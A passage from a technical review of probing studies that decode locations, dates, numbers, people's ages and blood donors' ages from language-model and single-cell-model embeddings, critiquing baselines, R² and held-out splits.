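R² understates how much better the language models locate places than the entity vectors do. It is calculated from squared errors, so a few places predicted on the wrong continent can outweigh thousands of accurate predictions. Half of Llama-2's predictions fall within 758 km of the true location, roughly the distance from London to Zurich, compared with 2,448 km for the entity vectors, or about London to Athens. Pythia has the same R² as the entity vectors but half their median error.

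Entity vectors also have two advantages over the transformers. Each vector already represents a specific place or person, whereas Llama-2 has to infer which one a name refers to. And Wikipedia2Vec was trained on Wikipedia, the source of the lists. Barenholtz therefore presents entity vectors as proof that fixed associations can produce such scores, not as a fair comparison with the transformers.

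Probes predict a place's coordinates much more accurately from a later layer of Llama-2 than from its embedding matrix. Averaging the matrix's rows for all the tokens in a place's name gives an R² of 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, no better than ordinary word vectors. The later layer gives 0.88 for both. (These figures are for the 6,690 test places that GloVe covers, as are those for places in the next section.) The improvement could come from identifying which place the name refers to, from recalling where it is, or both.

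Barenholtz concludes only that a good probe score on new names doesn't distinguish a world model from word associations, not that language models lack world models. Barenholtz also notes that models larger than Llama-2-7B, the largest tested, may do better, and that averaging probably understates what word associations can do because it ignores word order.

### The right country, but little order within it

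A probe can have a very high R² even if it gets every country upside down. Take three countries with three towns each:

| Country | True latitudes | Predicted latitudes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8°, 10°, 12° | 12°, 10°, 8° |
| B | 33°, 35°, 37° | 37°, 35°, 33° |
| C | 58°, 60°, 62° | 62°, 60°, 58° |

Within each country, the correlation between true and predicted latitude is −1. But the squared errors sum to only 96, while the squared deviations from the overall mean sum to 3,774, so R² is 1 − 96/3,774, or 0.97. Predicting the same latitude for every town in a country (10°, 35° and 60° for the three countries) would raise R² to 0.99.

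In the real data, country and century account for nearly all the variation in coordinates and dates. Predicting each place's coordinates from its country's average gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any probe in either study. For historical figures, predicting from the century alone gives an R² that rounds to 1.00. Within countries, Llama-2's predictions correlate with the true values at 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. Pythia's correlations are 0.20 and 0.12, and GloVe's are 0.06 and 0.05. Within centuries, no method's correlation exceeds 0.14.

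Barenholtz concludes that the transformers' advantage lies mostly in coarse sorting. For dates, however, weak order within centuries is also what a continuous but blurred timeline would produce. Death years within one century have a standard deviation of only about 29 years, while Llama-2's errors have one of over 200. If a probe's errors are noise that ignores the boundaries between groups, the correlation to expect within groups is

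r = √(R²w / (R²w + 1 − R²))

where w is the share of the variance that lies within groups, here 0.004. For Llama-2, Pythia and GloVe, whose R² values are 0.78, 0.70 and 0.50, the formula gives 0.12, 0.10 and 0.06. The measured correlations are 0.12, 0.10 and 0.05. They therefore provide no evidence that the models sort people into centuries instead of placing them on a timeline.

For places, the same formula gives 0.48 and 0.42 for Llama-2, well above the measured 0.35 and 0.23. For GloVe, it gives about 0.18, three times the measured values. So the probes rely on country more than a blurred map would.

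That may be partly because of how the probe is trained. Training minimises the total squared error, and about 96% of the variance lies between countries, so directions that only separate towns within a country barely reduce the error. Barenholtz removed everything in Llama-2's embeddings that a linear map could predict from the country and trained a new probe on what remained. Its overall R² was nearly zero, but it ordered places within countries with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The embeddings therefore contain considerably more local geography than the original probe used.

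After Barenholtz also removed whatever static word vectors could predict beyond the country, the correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39, compared with 0.54 and 0.52 after removing random directions with the same variance. This is some of the best evidence that Llama-2 contains geographical information beyond country membership and the associations in static word vectors.

### Leaving out whole continents and periods

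Leaving out a single country is a mild test, as leaving out 2° blocks of the United States was for AlphaEarth. Barenholtz left out one continent at a time, and every method then predicted coordinates less accurately than always guessing their mean would. For Llama-2, R² was 0.89 for both coordinates with random splits, but fell to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude when continents were left out. For the entity vectors, it was −0.03 for latitude and −0.68 for longitude.

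These failures don't rule out a map of longitude, because longitude wraps around. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025) found that a sphere fitted the embeddings of cities better than a flat plane or a cylinder in every model it tested. Suppose an embedding contained a perfect globe, with a place on the equator at longitude λ having the values cos λ and sin λ along two directions. A linear probe trained on places spread evenly from 20° west to 180° east would reach an R² of 0.98 on those places, but it would predict a longitude of about 67° east for a town at 90° west, an error of 157°.

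With the Americas left out, the median longitude errors in Barenholtz's test were between 142° and 153° for GloVe, Word2Vec, Pythia and Llama-2. In the example, a probe that always predicted the average longitude would be off by 170°, so this test barely distinguishes embeddings that encode a perfect globe from embeddings with no information about location. Predicting a place's three coordinates on a sphere would be fairer, because a linear probe could then place an unseen continent correctly if the embeddings encoded a perfect globe.

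The poor results for latitude are more damaging because latitude doesn't wrap around, and on a globe it rises steadily along one axis. When a continent was left out of the training data for the probe on Llama-2, the median latitude error there was 34° for Europe, 54° for Oceania and only 6.5° for Asia. Whatever directions the probe learned for "north" did not carry over reliably to the continents that had been left out.

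Dates generalised somewhat better. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods of equal size and left out one at a time. R² was negative for all the static vectors but 0.11 for Pythia and 0.19 for Llama-2. Llama-2's median error was 97 years for people who died between 1600 and 1814, compared with 183 for GloVe. For the earliest period, which ends in 1150, Llama-2's median error was 509 years. The probe can interpolate for the three middle periods but has to extrapolate for the first and last.

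Time axes built from commercial text-embedding models can also fail outside the period used to define them. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) built a time axis by subtracting the embeddings of a few early texts from those of a few late ones. It ordered US presidents' State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019 well. It also worked for days of newspaper coverage between the dates that defined it, but not for days before or after them. The researchers think the axis follows changes in the news over a particular period, not time in general.

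### How word counts can produce a map

Why should counts of neighbouring words reveal where places are? Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, give a mathematical answer. They assume that how often two place names or dates occur together depends on how common each is and how far apart they are:

P(i, j) = P(i) · P(j) · C(distance between i and j)

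Here P(i, j) is the probability that words i and j occur near each other, and C is some function of distance. Karkada and colleagues show that real text roughly follows this pattern for months, years and US states. They then prove that, for evenly spaced items, the values along each principal component of word vectors learned from such counts form a wave, rising and falling smoothly with the item's position. If C falls smoothly with distance, the strongest components are the slowest waves.

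A linear probe can add these waves to approximate a straight line. For longitude around a full circle, the slowest wave alone gives an R² of 0.61, the three slowest give 0.83, and the ten slowest give 0.94. A probe can therefore decode longitude from a handful of directions even if no single direction represents it.

When Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences between months from the Wikipedia counts, the months still formed a circle in the right order. Other seasonal words provide enough information to order them. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August". The researchers found similar shapes in the internal embeddings of large language models, but their proofs only cover word vectors.

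Two other findings fit this account. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, cite earlier work that predicted the positions of places in Middle-earth from word counts in *The Lord of the Rings*. They also probed many models on Gurnee and Tegmark's list of places worldwide and found that larger models gave more accurate results, but with errors spread more unevenly between countries. Errors tended to be smaller for places whose country's name appeared more often in the training text.

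If Karkada and colleagues are right, word associations can produce a map of a kind by giving nearby places similar embeddings. A strong word-vector baseline would then explain where the map comes from, not show that there is none. But it would make a high probe score weaker evidence that the model has anything more sophisticated than a record of which words occur together.

### A map of the night sky in larger models

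Models newer than Llama-2, which dates from 2023, may have learned more. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (Berdnikov and Liokumovich, 2026) tested seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters on the positions of 188 stars, constellations and other objects. The prompts were about closeness, such as "the closest constellation to X is". For each object, a probe trained on the other objects predicted its three coordinates on a sphere. In all but one model, R² peaked at 65% to 85%, with median errors as low as 12° to 21°.

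The position information was prominent and often appeared in the eight strongest principal components, although measuring how much of the variance it explains would require an encoding probe. With general prompts about an object's age or discovery, the position information was weak and absent from the top eight components. The prompt affected the results far more than in the Llama-2 study.

Constellations could play the same role for stars as countries do for places on Earth. A constellation typically has a radius of 10° to 15°, and when the probe has to place a star, its training data still includes other stars from the same constellation. A model that encoded only each star's constellation could therefore achieve errors not far from the best ones reported. Berdnikov and Liokumovich did not run a word-vector baseline, and list co-occurrence as a possible explanation that still needs testing.

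The embeddings of gpt-oss-120b yielded the least accurate map, but when the model was asked directly and allowed to reason, it gave coordinates within 1° for more than 70% of the objects. Other models also stated positions far more accurately than the probes could read them, so those answers probably don't come from the decoded sphere.

### Do the models use these directions?

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that embeddings represent the world only if they match it and the model uses that match in a way that explains its success at some task. A match alone is not enough. Such matches are easy to find, and this one might exist only because the embeddings match patterns in text, which match geography.

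Gurnee and Tegmark found some evidence from single neurons that language models use information about dates and places. The activation of one neuron in Llama-2-7B has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. When they fixed its activation at different values while the model completed sentences saying that a work "was written in 19", the predicted decade changed. Switching off one neuron that tracks location hurt predictions most where the next word was often "Europe", and switching off another hurt them most for codes that classify a town's climate. Both effects show that the location neurons influence predictions, but the same effects could occur in a model that represented only broad regions.

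Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, edited whole embeddings in two models with under 2 billion parameters. When they moved a city's embedding so that a probe predicted its location more accurately, the models became better at naming its country, and moving it the other way made them worse. But an edit towards a city's true location probably also moves the embedding towards its country, so this result doesn't show whether the models use a map of locations or only know which country each city is in. A better test would be to ask the models which of two towns in the same country is further north, before and after such an edit.

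A network can form a map when its task requires one. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small transformers on geometric problems about 5,075 real cities, such as finding the distance between two of them. The cities had arbitrary codes instead of names, so the networks could not draw on associations with other words. In networks trained on seven types of problem, the two strongest principal components alone showed a recognisable world map.

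Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. Further training on angles let the network use the new cities in all seven types of problem. Training on distances let it answer distance questions about them, but not use them in any of the other six types.

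## Ages and birth years in language models

A language model can get information about age from at least three sources: a prompt may state a patient's age, the training data may include a famous person's year of birth, and a user's writing may hint at how old they are. Probes have recovered all three kinds of information, but the scores mean different things. Probes decode stated ages almost perfectly, but the prompt already contains the number, and the usual score is based on a distorted representation of the embeddings. Birth years lie along a few directions in the embeddings. Moving an embedding along one of these directions changes the year the model gives, and often changes other facts too. Probes for a user's age have reached 98% accuracy, but they were tested on conversations where word counts predict age just as well.

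### An age stated in the prompt

In *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025) looked for the layers that hold medical knowledge in five open models with 27 to 120 billion parameters. To study age, they gave the models sentences such as "He is 20 years old", varying the age from 1 to 100 and the subject among "he", "she" and "someone". At each layer, they reduced the embeddings to two coordinates, fitted a linear regression of age on those coordinates, and calculated its R².

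| Model | Best layer | Average over layers | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| MedGemma-27B | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.63 |

The first column overstates the models' performance because each figure is the highest of several dozen scores. Tokenization may explain some of the differences in the other two columns. Llama and GPT-OSS have a single token for every number up to 999, while Qwen and the Gemma models split 67 into a 6 and a 7 and have to combine them.

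Plots of the two coordinates show more than the scores do. In Llama, the ages form a path that bends at many layers and sometimes changes direction completely, and the path differs between "she" and "he". At layer 37, the path breaks between 17 and 18. The break is largest for "she" but also appears with the other two words. Marinescu and colleagues conclude that age is not a separate dimension of the model, and suggest that Llama may treat minors as a separate group, possibly with its own biases.

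#### What the projection does to the score

The two coordinates come from UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional data as a flat plot. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours (15 in this study, judged by the angle between embeddings), then arranges the points to keep linked ones close together. This can stretch distances and bend straight lines, so a linear regression on a UMAP plot is not a linear probe of the embedding.

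The score can be too high or too low. Suppose the ages lie along a wide spiral, so that no single direction puts them in order but each age is still nearest to the ages just above and below it. UMAP may unroll the spiral into an almost straight line, which would give an R² close to 1. It may also bend a straight line of ages into a curve, which would lower the R².

R² is also a poor measure of how straight the path in the plot is. If evenly spaced ages form a half circle, a linear regression on the two coordinates still gives an R² of 0.99. Three quarters of a circle gives 0.90, and a full circle gives 0.61, the same as for longitude. The scores of about 0.6 at the last layers of Gemma and Qwen could therefore come from ages in perfect order around a circle, with no information lost.

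UMAP can also exaggerate gaps. If the step from 17 to 18 is large enough that few links cross it, UMAP places the ages on either side far apart, and the width of the gap no longer reflects the size of the step. The distances between consecutive ages in the original embeddings would show how large the break is, and a ridge probe tested on held-out ages would show how well a single direction predicts age.

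#### A number or an age?

The high scores may reflect only the number in the prompt. Prompts such as "He has 20 coins" might score just as well, and the study does not include them as a control. The break at 18 is better evidence that Llama represents age specifically, because 18 is a legal threshold for people. This evidence would be convincing if prompts about coins showed no break at 18.

Another of the study's experiments tests whether the models use a stated age. For a 75-year-old with memory problems, the expected diagnosis is dementia, and for a 5-year-old it is epilepsy. The researchers ran the prompt about the 5-year-old but replaced one layer's output with its output from the prompt about the 75-year-old, then measured how far the model's preference moved towards dementia. This technique, activation patching, can show which layers carry the difference between the two prompts. But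 it replaces everything the layer adds, so it doesn't show that any particular direction represents age.

The study used patching and three other methods to make a map, which places age in Llama's first few layers. However, the methods used different questions, including how long people live around the world and when someone legally becomes an adult. So "age" on the map covers general knowledge about age as well as a patient's stated age.

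### Numbers as waves

Ages may form curves because of how language models represent numbers in general. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reviews evidence that models encode numbers as waves with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For a period T, two directions in the embedding hold the values cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T), so as the number n increases, these values trace a circle and return to the start after T steps.

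On a circle with a period of 10, the numbers 17, 27 and 67 fall on the same point, so this circle encodes only the last digit. On a circle with a period of 100, they fall on different points, but 17 and 18 are only 3.6° apart and easy to confuse. The circles with long periods give the approximate value and those with short periods make it exact, like the hands of a clock.

A linear probe can only add these waves together, and their sums approximate a straight line poorly. For the numbers 0 to 99 and the six periods above, the best possible R² is 0.79, even though the waves identify every number exactly. The errors are largest at the ends of the range, where the slowest wave completes its cycle. The best linear probe would predict 44 for the number 0 and 55 for the number 99. These errors arise because the probe is linear, so the R² alone could wrongly suggest that the model represents numbers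 imprecisely. Real models can score higher if they also use slower waves or a linear component, as in the number spiral that Lee and colleagues list.

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, built a probe that learns a set of sine waves, each with its own frequency, height and offset, and uses them to choose among the whole numbers from 0 to 999. They tested it at every layer of six models, on numbers absent from the probe's training data that appeared in ordinary text about subjects such as medicine and cooking. In most cases it identified the exact number more than 90% of the time, and it did better than earlier probes that didn't use waves.

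The exceptions were mostly at the first and last layers, where the information about a number is spread over many more features. This spread could also have contributed to the low last-layer scores for age in Gemma and Qwen. Probes trained on ordinary text also worked on arithmetic problems, but probes trained on arithmetic did much worse on ordinary text.

A language model may represent a property as a circle in its embeddings without using that circle to compute. Language models represent the months as a circle, but *Arithmetic in the Wild* found that Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" by ordinary addition rather than by turning halfway round the circle. It computes 8 + 6 = 14 with the same waves it uses for other numbers, and its late layers convert the result back to a position on the circle, which is February.

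### The birth year of a known person

A model that gives the philosopher Karl Popper's birth year, 1902, must have learned it in training, like the years of death in the previous section. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, asked models for the birth years of 1,000 well-known people. They did the same for five other properties, including the populations and elevations of places. They then used partial least squares, as the word-feature studies did, to predict the answer from the embedding of the name's last token.

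In Llama-2-13B, seven directions predicted birth years with an R² of 0.91, while the shuffled controls did not predict them. Elevation was the hardest property to predict, with an R² of 0.43. Across properties and models, two or three directions were typically enough to reach 80% of the best R², and two to six were enough to reach 95%. By this measure, birth year is encoded along a few directions of the embedding rather than one.

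The probe's target was the birth year in the model's answer, whether or not it was correct. This is sensible for explaining the model's answers, but it means a probe could score perfectly even if the model got every birth year wrong.

#### Moving the embedding

Heinzerling and Inui tested whether the model uses these directions by adding a multiple of one direction to the embeddings around the name, in five neighbouring layers, and asking the question again. The table shows some of Llama-2-13B's answers for Popper. The largest steps they tried, 1 and −1, were based on the range in the training data.

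| Step | Direction 1 | Direction 5 | Direction 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 | 1906 |
| −0.4 | 1619 | 1882 | 1901 |
| −0.1 | 1887 | 1882 | 1902 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 | 1902 |
| 0.3 | 1929 | 1929 | 1902 |
| 0.5 | 1932 | 1964 | 1929 |
| 1.0 | 1941 | 2012 | 1929 |

The answers change, so at least some of these directions influence the model's output. In the probe, direction 1 has the strongest link to the stated birth year, but moving along direction 5 changes the answer most consistently. The rank correlation between step and year is 0.98 for direction 5 and 0.91 for direction 1. Across 100 people who were not used to find the directions, the mean rank correlation for birth year was 0.84.

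Even when a direction has a high rank correlation, equal steps along it can change the answer by very different amounts. Along direction 5, the answer jumps from 1968 at a step of 0.7 to 2012 at 0.8, and then stays at 2012. The jumps are larger for population. The first step along the top direction changed the model's answer for the population of Zittau, a German town, from 40,000 to 10 million, and further steps changed it to 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the model may be more likely to output numbers that are common in its training text, such as the populations of China and the world.

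#### Side effects

An intervention can also succeed for the wrong reason. If a direction only makes the model give larger numbers, moving along it would make the model give a later birth year for Popper, and a researcher who tested only birth years would conclude that the direction represents birth year. Researchers can check for this by asking the model about other properties after the same change.

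When Heinzerling and Inui did this, moving along the birth-year direction also changed the year of death the model gave, with a rank correlation of 0.68. Some of that is reasonable, since a person born 27 years later would probably die later too. But there were side effects across all pairs of properties, with an average correlation of 0.85 for the property they meant to change and 0.58 for the others. In the smaller Llama-2-7B, the figures were 0.65 and 0.53, so moving along a direction affected the other properties nearly as much as the intended one.

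The researchers' tentative explanation is that the smaller model represents many properties in a shared space for small and large quantities, while the larger one also has directions for specific properties. If so, the label "birth-year direction" would be much more accurate for the larger model.

#### The space between days of the week

Interventions also move embeddings to places they might never reach in normal use. The clearest evidence comes from the days of the week, which language models arrange in a circle. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that in Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. This suggested that the circle might represent time continuously, with hours filling the space between days.

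Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested that idea, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. Stating a clock time moved the embedding of a day by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

They then changed the embedding of "Wednesday" in sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving it halfway to the next day along the circle had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted. Moving it equally far in another direction, which they had found by comparing late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model represents time of day, but the information that affects its predictions lies off the circle.

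When the researchers moved an embedding around the circle of days at constant speed in an early layer, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between. The days therefore behave like seven separate states, and the researchers drew the curve that connects them. The same may be true of other smooth paths, including those for age, so a point halfway between the embeddings for 17 and 18 need not represent seventeen and a half. Separate states might also explain some of the jumps in Popper's birth year.

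### The age of an unknown writer

In *SocioProbe*, Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested whether language models can infer a writer's age from text, using about 5,300 Trustpilot product reviews whose writers had given their own age. They dropped everyone aged 35 to 45 and trained a non-linear probe to separate the younger writers from the older ones. Leaving out the middle age group makes the task easier, and a comparison of only two groups can't show whether the embeddings order people by age.

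The probes found some information about writers' age and gender in RoBERTa and DeBERTa. This information was spread more evenly across the layers than information about grammar, and it increased with the amount of training text, up to 30 billion words. Models that were better overall were not better at this task. DeBERTa clearly beat RoBERTa on grammar but not on age or gender.

#### Conversations written to reveal an age

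In 2024, researchers reported that Llama-2-Chat, an early chatbot, has an internal "user model". Linear probes on its embeddings identified a user's age group with 98% accuracy, compared with 25% for always guessing the most common group. Two language models, not real users, wrote the conversations while playing people of a given age group, so the true age was the one in their instructions.

As a baseline, *How High Is 0.6?* trained a linear classifier on only the counts of words and letter sequences in the same conversations. It also reached 98% accuracy. It did just as well on the user's messages alone, so the cues are in what the imaginary users wrote. When it was trained on conversations written by one of the language models and tested on the other's, its accuracy fell to 88%. Some of the cues are therefore specific to the model that wrote the text and unrelated to age.

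These results neither support nor refute the claim that the chatbot builds an internal representation of its user, because the baseline leaves only two percentage points for a probe to improve on. Testing the claim would require conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the user's age.

The output of such a probe also depends on its baseline, the score it gives a neutral message. *What gives you away*, a forum post, replicated the probes on another model and found that a neutral message already scored 94% male. Adding "mum of three" moved the score to 50%, and adding "dad of three" moved it to 99.6%. On the log-odds scale, both shifts are 2.75, in opposite directions. The 50% score therefore reflects as much evidence about gender as the 99.6% score, even though it looks like uncertainty. A probe for age needs the same comparison with a neutral message.

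#### What the model assumes about the user

A chatbot's guess about a user can be wrong and still affect its replies. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore trained probes to predict the model's own guesses. They collected these guesses by asking three models multiple-choice questions about the user in each conversation, covering 13 attributes such as gender and education.

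They also trained probes the older way, on prompts that begin with an explicit cue about the user. These probes had a macro-F1 of 0.98 to 0.99 on similar prompts but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations, where probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72. A direction that works for a stated attribute may therefore be of little use for an inferred one, so the near-perfect results for "He is 20 years old" may not hold for users who never mention their age.

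Holmov and colleagues also found that their interventions had side effects. They compressed each embedding into 128 numbers and changed those numbers to alter what the model inferred about the user. In Llama-3.1-8B, this changed 78% of the answers about the intended attribute, but also 37% of the answers about the other twelve attributes.

#### Estimating an age in years

*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) estimated age in years instead of age groups. It used a Qwen model that keeps a running summary of the text, called a recurrent state, which contains about 4.7 million numbers. The study used 8,192 of these numbers to predict the ages of 300 writers, testing on writers whose data it had not used for training. The average error was 6.6 years, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the median age. About 48% of the predictions were within five years, compared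 with 24% of the median guesses.

The study selected the 8,192 numbers without looking at anyone's age. They make up only 0.17% of the state but were enough to predict age, which suggests that the information is spread widely through the state rather than held in a single "age coordinate". But the comments come from SynthPAI, a collection of synthetic comments by invented people, so word counts might again predict age just as well. The study's baseline, guessing the median age, is too weak to rule that out.

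*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) used the chatbot histories of 1,057 people who had given their exact age in a survey. After a filter removed messages that disclosed personal details, the study prompted Llama-3.3-70B to place each person in one of four age brackets. This tests what the model can infer when prompted, but the same data would also suit a probe.

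Confounders remain a problem even when a probe is trained on real ages. Older people tend to write more formally, so the probe could be measuring formality instead of age. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) separated the two with texts whose writers' ages were recorded and whose style contradicted the stereotype for that age. Six leading models attributed these texts to writers of the wrong age. The study examined the models' answers, not their embeddings, but age probes should be tested on such texts too.

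## Donor age in models of blood cells

Unlike a language model, which can get a person's age from text, a single-cell model receives only measurements of gene activity. Any age that a probe recovers from it must therefore come from how blood changes as people get older. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Inflammation-linked aging signals in frozen single-cell foundation models*, looked for this information in two transformers, scGPT and Geneformer, neither of which had received anyone's age in training. Probes on their embeddings predicted donors' ages better than chance, but no better than probes on a 50-number summary of the raw gene activity. Much of the strongest signal came from the mix of cell types in the blood, which shifts with age, rather than from changes within the cells.

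### How the two models represent a cell

Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA copies of each gene in a cell, which shows how active the gene is. Geneformer turns these counts into a ranked list. Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions* that it divides each gene's activity by that gene's typical value across the training cells, then sorts the genes by the result. A gene with 6 copies and a typical value of 2 therefore ranks above one with 100 copies and a typical value of 100. During training, some positions in the list are hidden, and the model learns to predict which genes belong there. The newest versions were trained on about 104 million human cells. Kendiukhov mainly used the largest, which has 316 million parameters and 1,152 coordinates.

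scGPT keeps more of the measured amounts. It sorts a cell's gene activities into 50 bins and adds an embedding for the bin to an embedding for the gene. It also learns an embedding for the whole cell during training, whereas Geneformer's cell embedding is an average over genes. The version that Kendiukhov probed, at layer 9, has 512 coordinates.

Kedzierska, Crawford and colleagues (2025) had already given reason to doubt that these embeddings beat simpler summaries. In *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models*, they found that both models separated known cell types less well than the 2,000 most variable genes did. However, they tested the original, much smaller Geneformer, and Chen and colleagues report that the newer one groups cells by type better than the raw data does.

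### Five cohorts and a simpler summary

Kendiukhov used five collections of blood cells from donors of known age. Two are releases of the Asian Immune Diversity Atlas (AIDA), and the second appears to be an enlarged version of the first, with 117 more donors. Kendiukhov took 3,000 cells from each collection, divided the donors into four age classes at the quartiles, and trained a logistic-regression probe to predict the class from a single cell's embedding. No donor had cells in both the training set and the test set.

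The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the four classes' accuracies, so guessing gives 0.25. The baseline is the same probe run on the first 50 principal components of gene activity. For the shuffled control, the table gives the 95th percentile of the scores.

| Cohort | Donors | Better of the two models | 50 principal components | Shuffled ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDA, first release | 504 | 0.337 | 0.353 | 0.265 |
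| AIDA, second release | 622 | 0.322 | 0.384 | 0.264 |
| Allen, plasma cells | 225 | 0.289 | 0.347 | 0.267 |
| Allen, immune atlas | 108 | 0.285 | 0.302 | 0.263 |
| Yazar | 940 | 0.288 | 0.299 | 0.261 |

Donor age can be decoded in every cohort, but the principal components predict it at least as well as either model. In three cohorts the gap is under 0.02, which is too small to interpret, since Geneformer's own score varied by more than that across three analyses of the second AIDA release (0.322, 0.344 and 0.357). The gaps of about 0.06 in the other two cohorts are harder to dismiss.

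Larger models may narrow the gap, since three sizes of Geneformer scored 0.279, 0.324 and 0.357, from smallest to largest. Training scGPT specifically to predict age doesn't seem to give it much of an advantage over logistic regression. In *Discovering Candidate Anti-Aging Perturbations Using a Foundation Model for Gene Expression*, a version trained to separate cells of donors under 60 from those of older donors had an average AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.89 for logistic regression on the same genes.

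The scores are low partly because each prediction uses one cell, while age is a property of the donor. Kendiukhov also averaged the expression of up to 30 genes from an established age predictor over each donor's cells. These averages scored 0.336 in the Allen immune atlas and 0.313 in the Yazar cohort, higher than both models. But with 3,000 cells per cohort, the second AIDA release has only about five cells per donor and the Yazar cohort about three. The single-cell scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a probe could predict age from hundreds of embeddings of the same person's cells.

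#### Random weights

Kendiukhov also ran the untrained control, on 700 cells from the second AIDA release. With random weights, Geneformer's balanced accuracy fell from 0.344 to 0.236, which is no better than guessing. Its age signal therefore depends on training, even though age is no easier to read from the trained model than from the principal components.

Replacing scGPT's trained weights with random ones barely changed the score at layer 9, from 0.276 to 0.278. There was little signal to lose in this sample, since the same layer had scored 0.316 on the 3,000 cells. A larger sample might show some benefit of training, but there is no evidence that scGPT learned anything about age that a probe can read at this layer.

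### Why whole donors must be held out

If the cells were split at random, most test cells would share a donor with cells in the training set. All of a donor's cells carry the same age, so the probe could predict a test cell's age by matching it to training cells from the same donor. With five cells per donor and a five-fold split, the chance that a test cell has at least one such match in training is 1 − (1/5)⁴, or 99.8%.

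Cang and Sun (2026), in *Cell-level random splits leak group-owned answers in single-cell benchmarks*, measured how much this matters in 34,000 brain cells from 85 donors, 40 of whom had dementia. With a random split, a classifier diagnosed about 74 of the 85 donors correctly, with an AUC of 0.96. When they held out whole donors, it diagnosed 59 correctly, and the AUC fell to 0.76.

They then shuffled the diagnoses between donors, so that all of a donor's cells still shared one label. The labels no longer carried any information about dementia, yet the random split still gave an AUC of 0.96. Holding out donors gave 0.49, about chance. Shuffling the labels cell by cell, as is usual, would not have revealed the problem, because cells from the same donor would no longer have shared a label.

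The inflation depends on how easily a classifier can recognise a donor. In the dementia data, the training cell most similar to a test cell came from the same donor 44% of the time, compared with 1% by chance. Donors were harder to recognise from Geneformer's embeddings of blood cells. Kendiukhov trained a probe to identify which of 192 donors a cell came from, and it was right for only 1.6% to 3.9% of cells, compared with 0.5% by chance. A random split might therefore have inflated the age scores less than the dementia scores. But the probe was trained on very few cells per donor, and the risk of inflation would grow with more cells.

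Donor differences can affect even the classification of cell type, which is a property of the cell rather than the donor. In the lung, Ghenciulescu, Reinders and Mahfouz (2026) found that accuracy on the finest cell types fell from about 97% to below 90% when they held out donors (*Donor-specific, but not sex-specific, signatures dominate cell-type classification*). Chen, Li and Battle (2026) also found lower accuracy on held-out donors in blood, but almost no gap where the cell types were very easy to tell apart (*Evaluation design shapes estimates of cross-donor generalization in single-cell classification of cell-type*).

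### No dominant axis for age

Kendiukhov next asked whether age forms a clean axis through the whole set of embeddings. The test combined three statistics:

- The participation ratio estimates how many directions carry the variance. It is (Σλ)²/Σλ², where each λ is the variance along one principal component. It equals 1 if a single component has all the variance and 10 if ten components share it equally.
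- The second statistic is the strongest correlation between age and any of the top principal components.
- The silhouette score measures whether cells from the same age class lie closer to each other than to cells from other classes.

None of the five cohorts passed. Age is decodable from these embeddings, but it isn't one of the main ways in which they vary.

Age could fail the geometry test and still have a direction in the embeddings. A T cell and a monocyte from the same person differ far more than two T cells from people of different ages, so the top components probably follow cell type. If one direction held only 1% of the variance but tracked age perfectly, age could fail the test even though a linear probe would predict it without error. A regression on age in years, compared with a non-linear probe, would better test whether one direction is enough to predict age.

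Some evidence suggests that different types of cell age along different directions. Kendiukhov analysed monocytes, one kind of T cell and natural killer cells separately, and found no overlap between their ten most age-related features. The features came from separately trained networks and were numbered independently in each, so the lack of overlap is informative only if the comparison used the features' genes or directions. Training a probe on monocytes and testing it on T cells would be a simpler way to settle the question.

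### Splitting an embedding into sparse features

To look for age outside the main components, Kendiukhov used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each embedding as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* sets out the usual form. For an embedding x, the encoder computes an activation zᵢ for every feature i:

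zᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·(x − b) + cᵢ)

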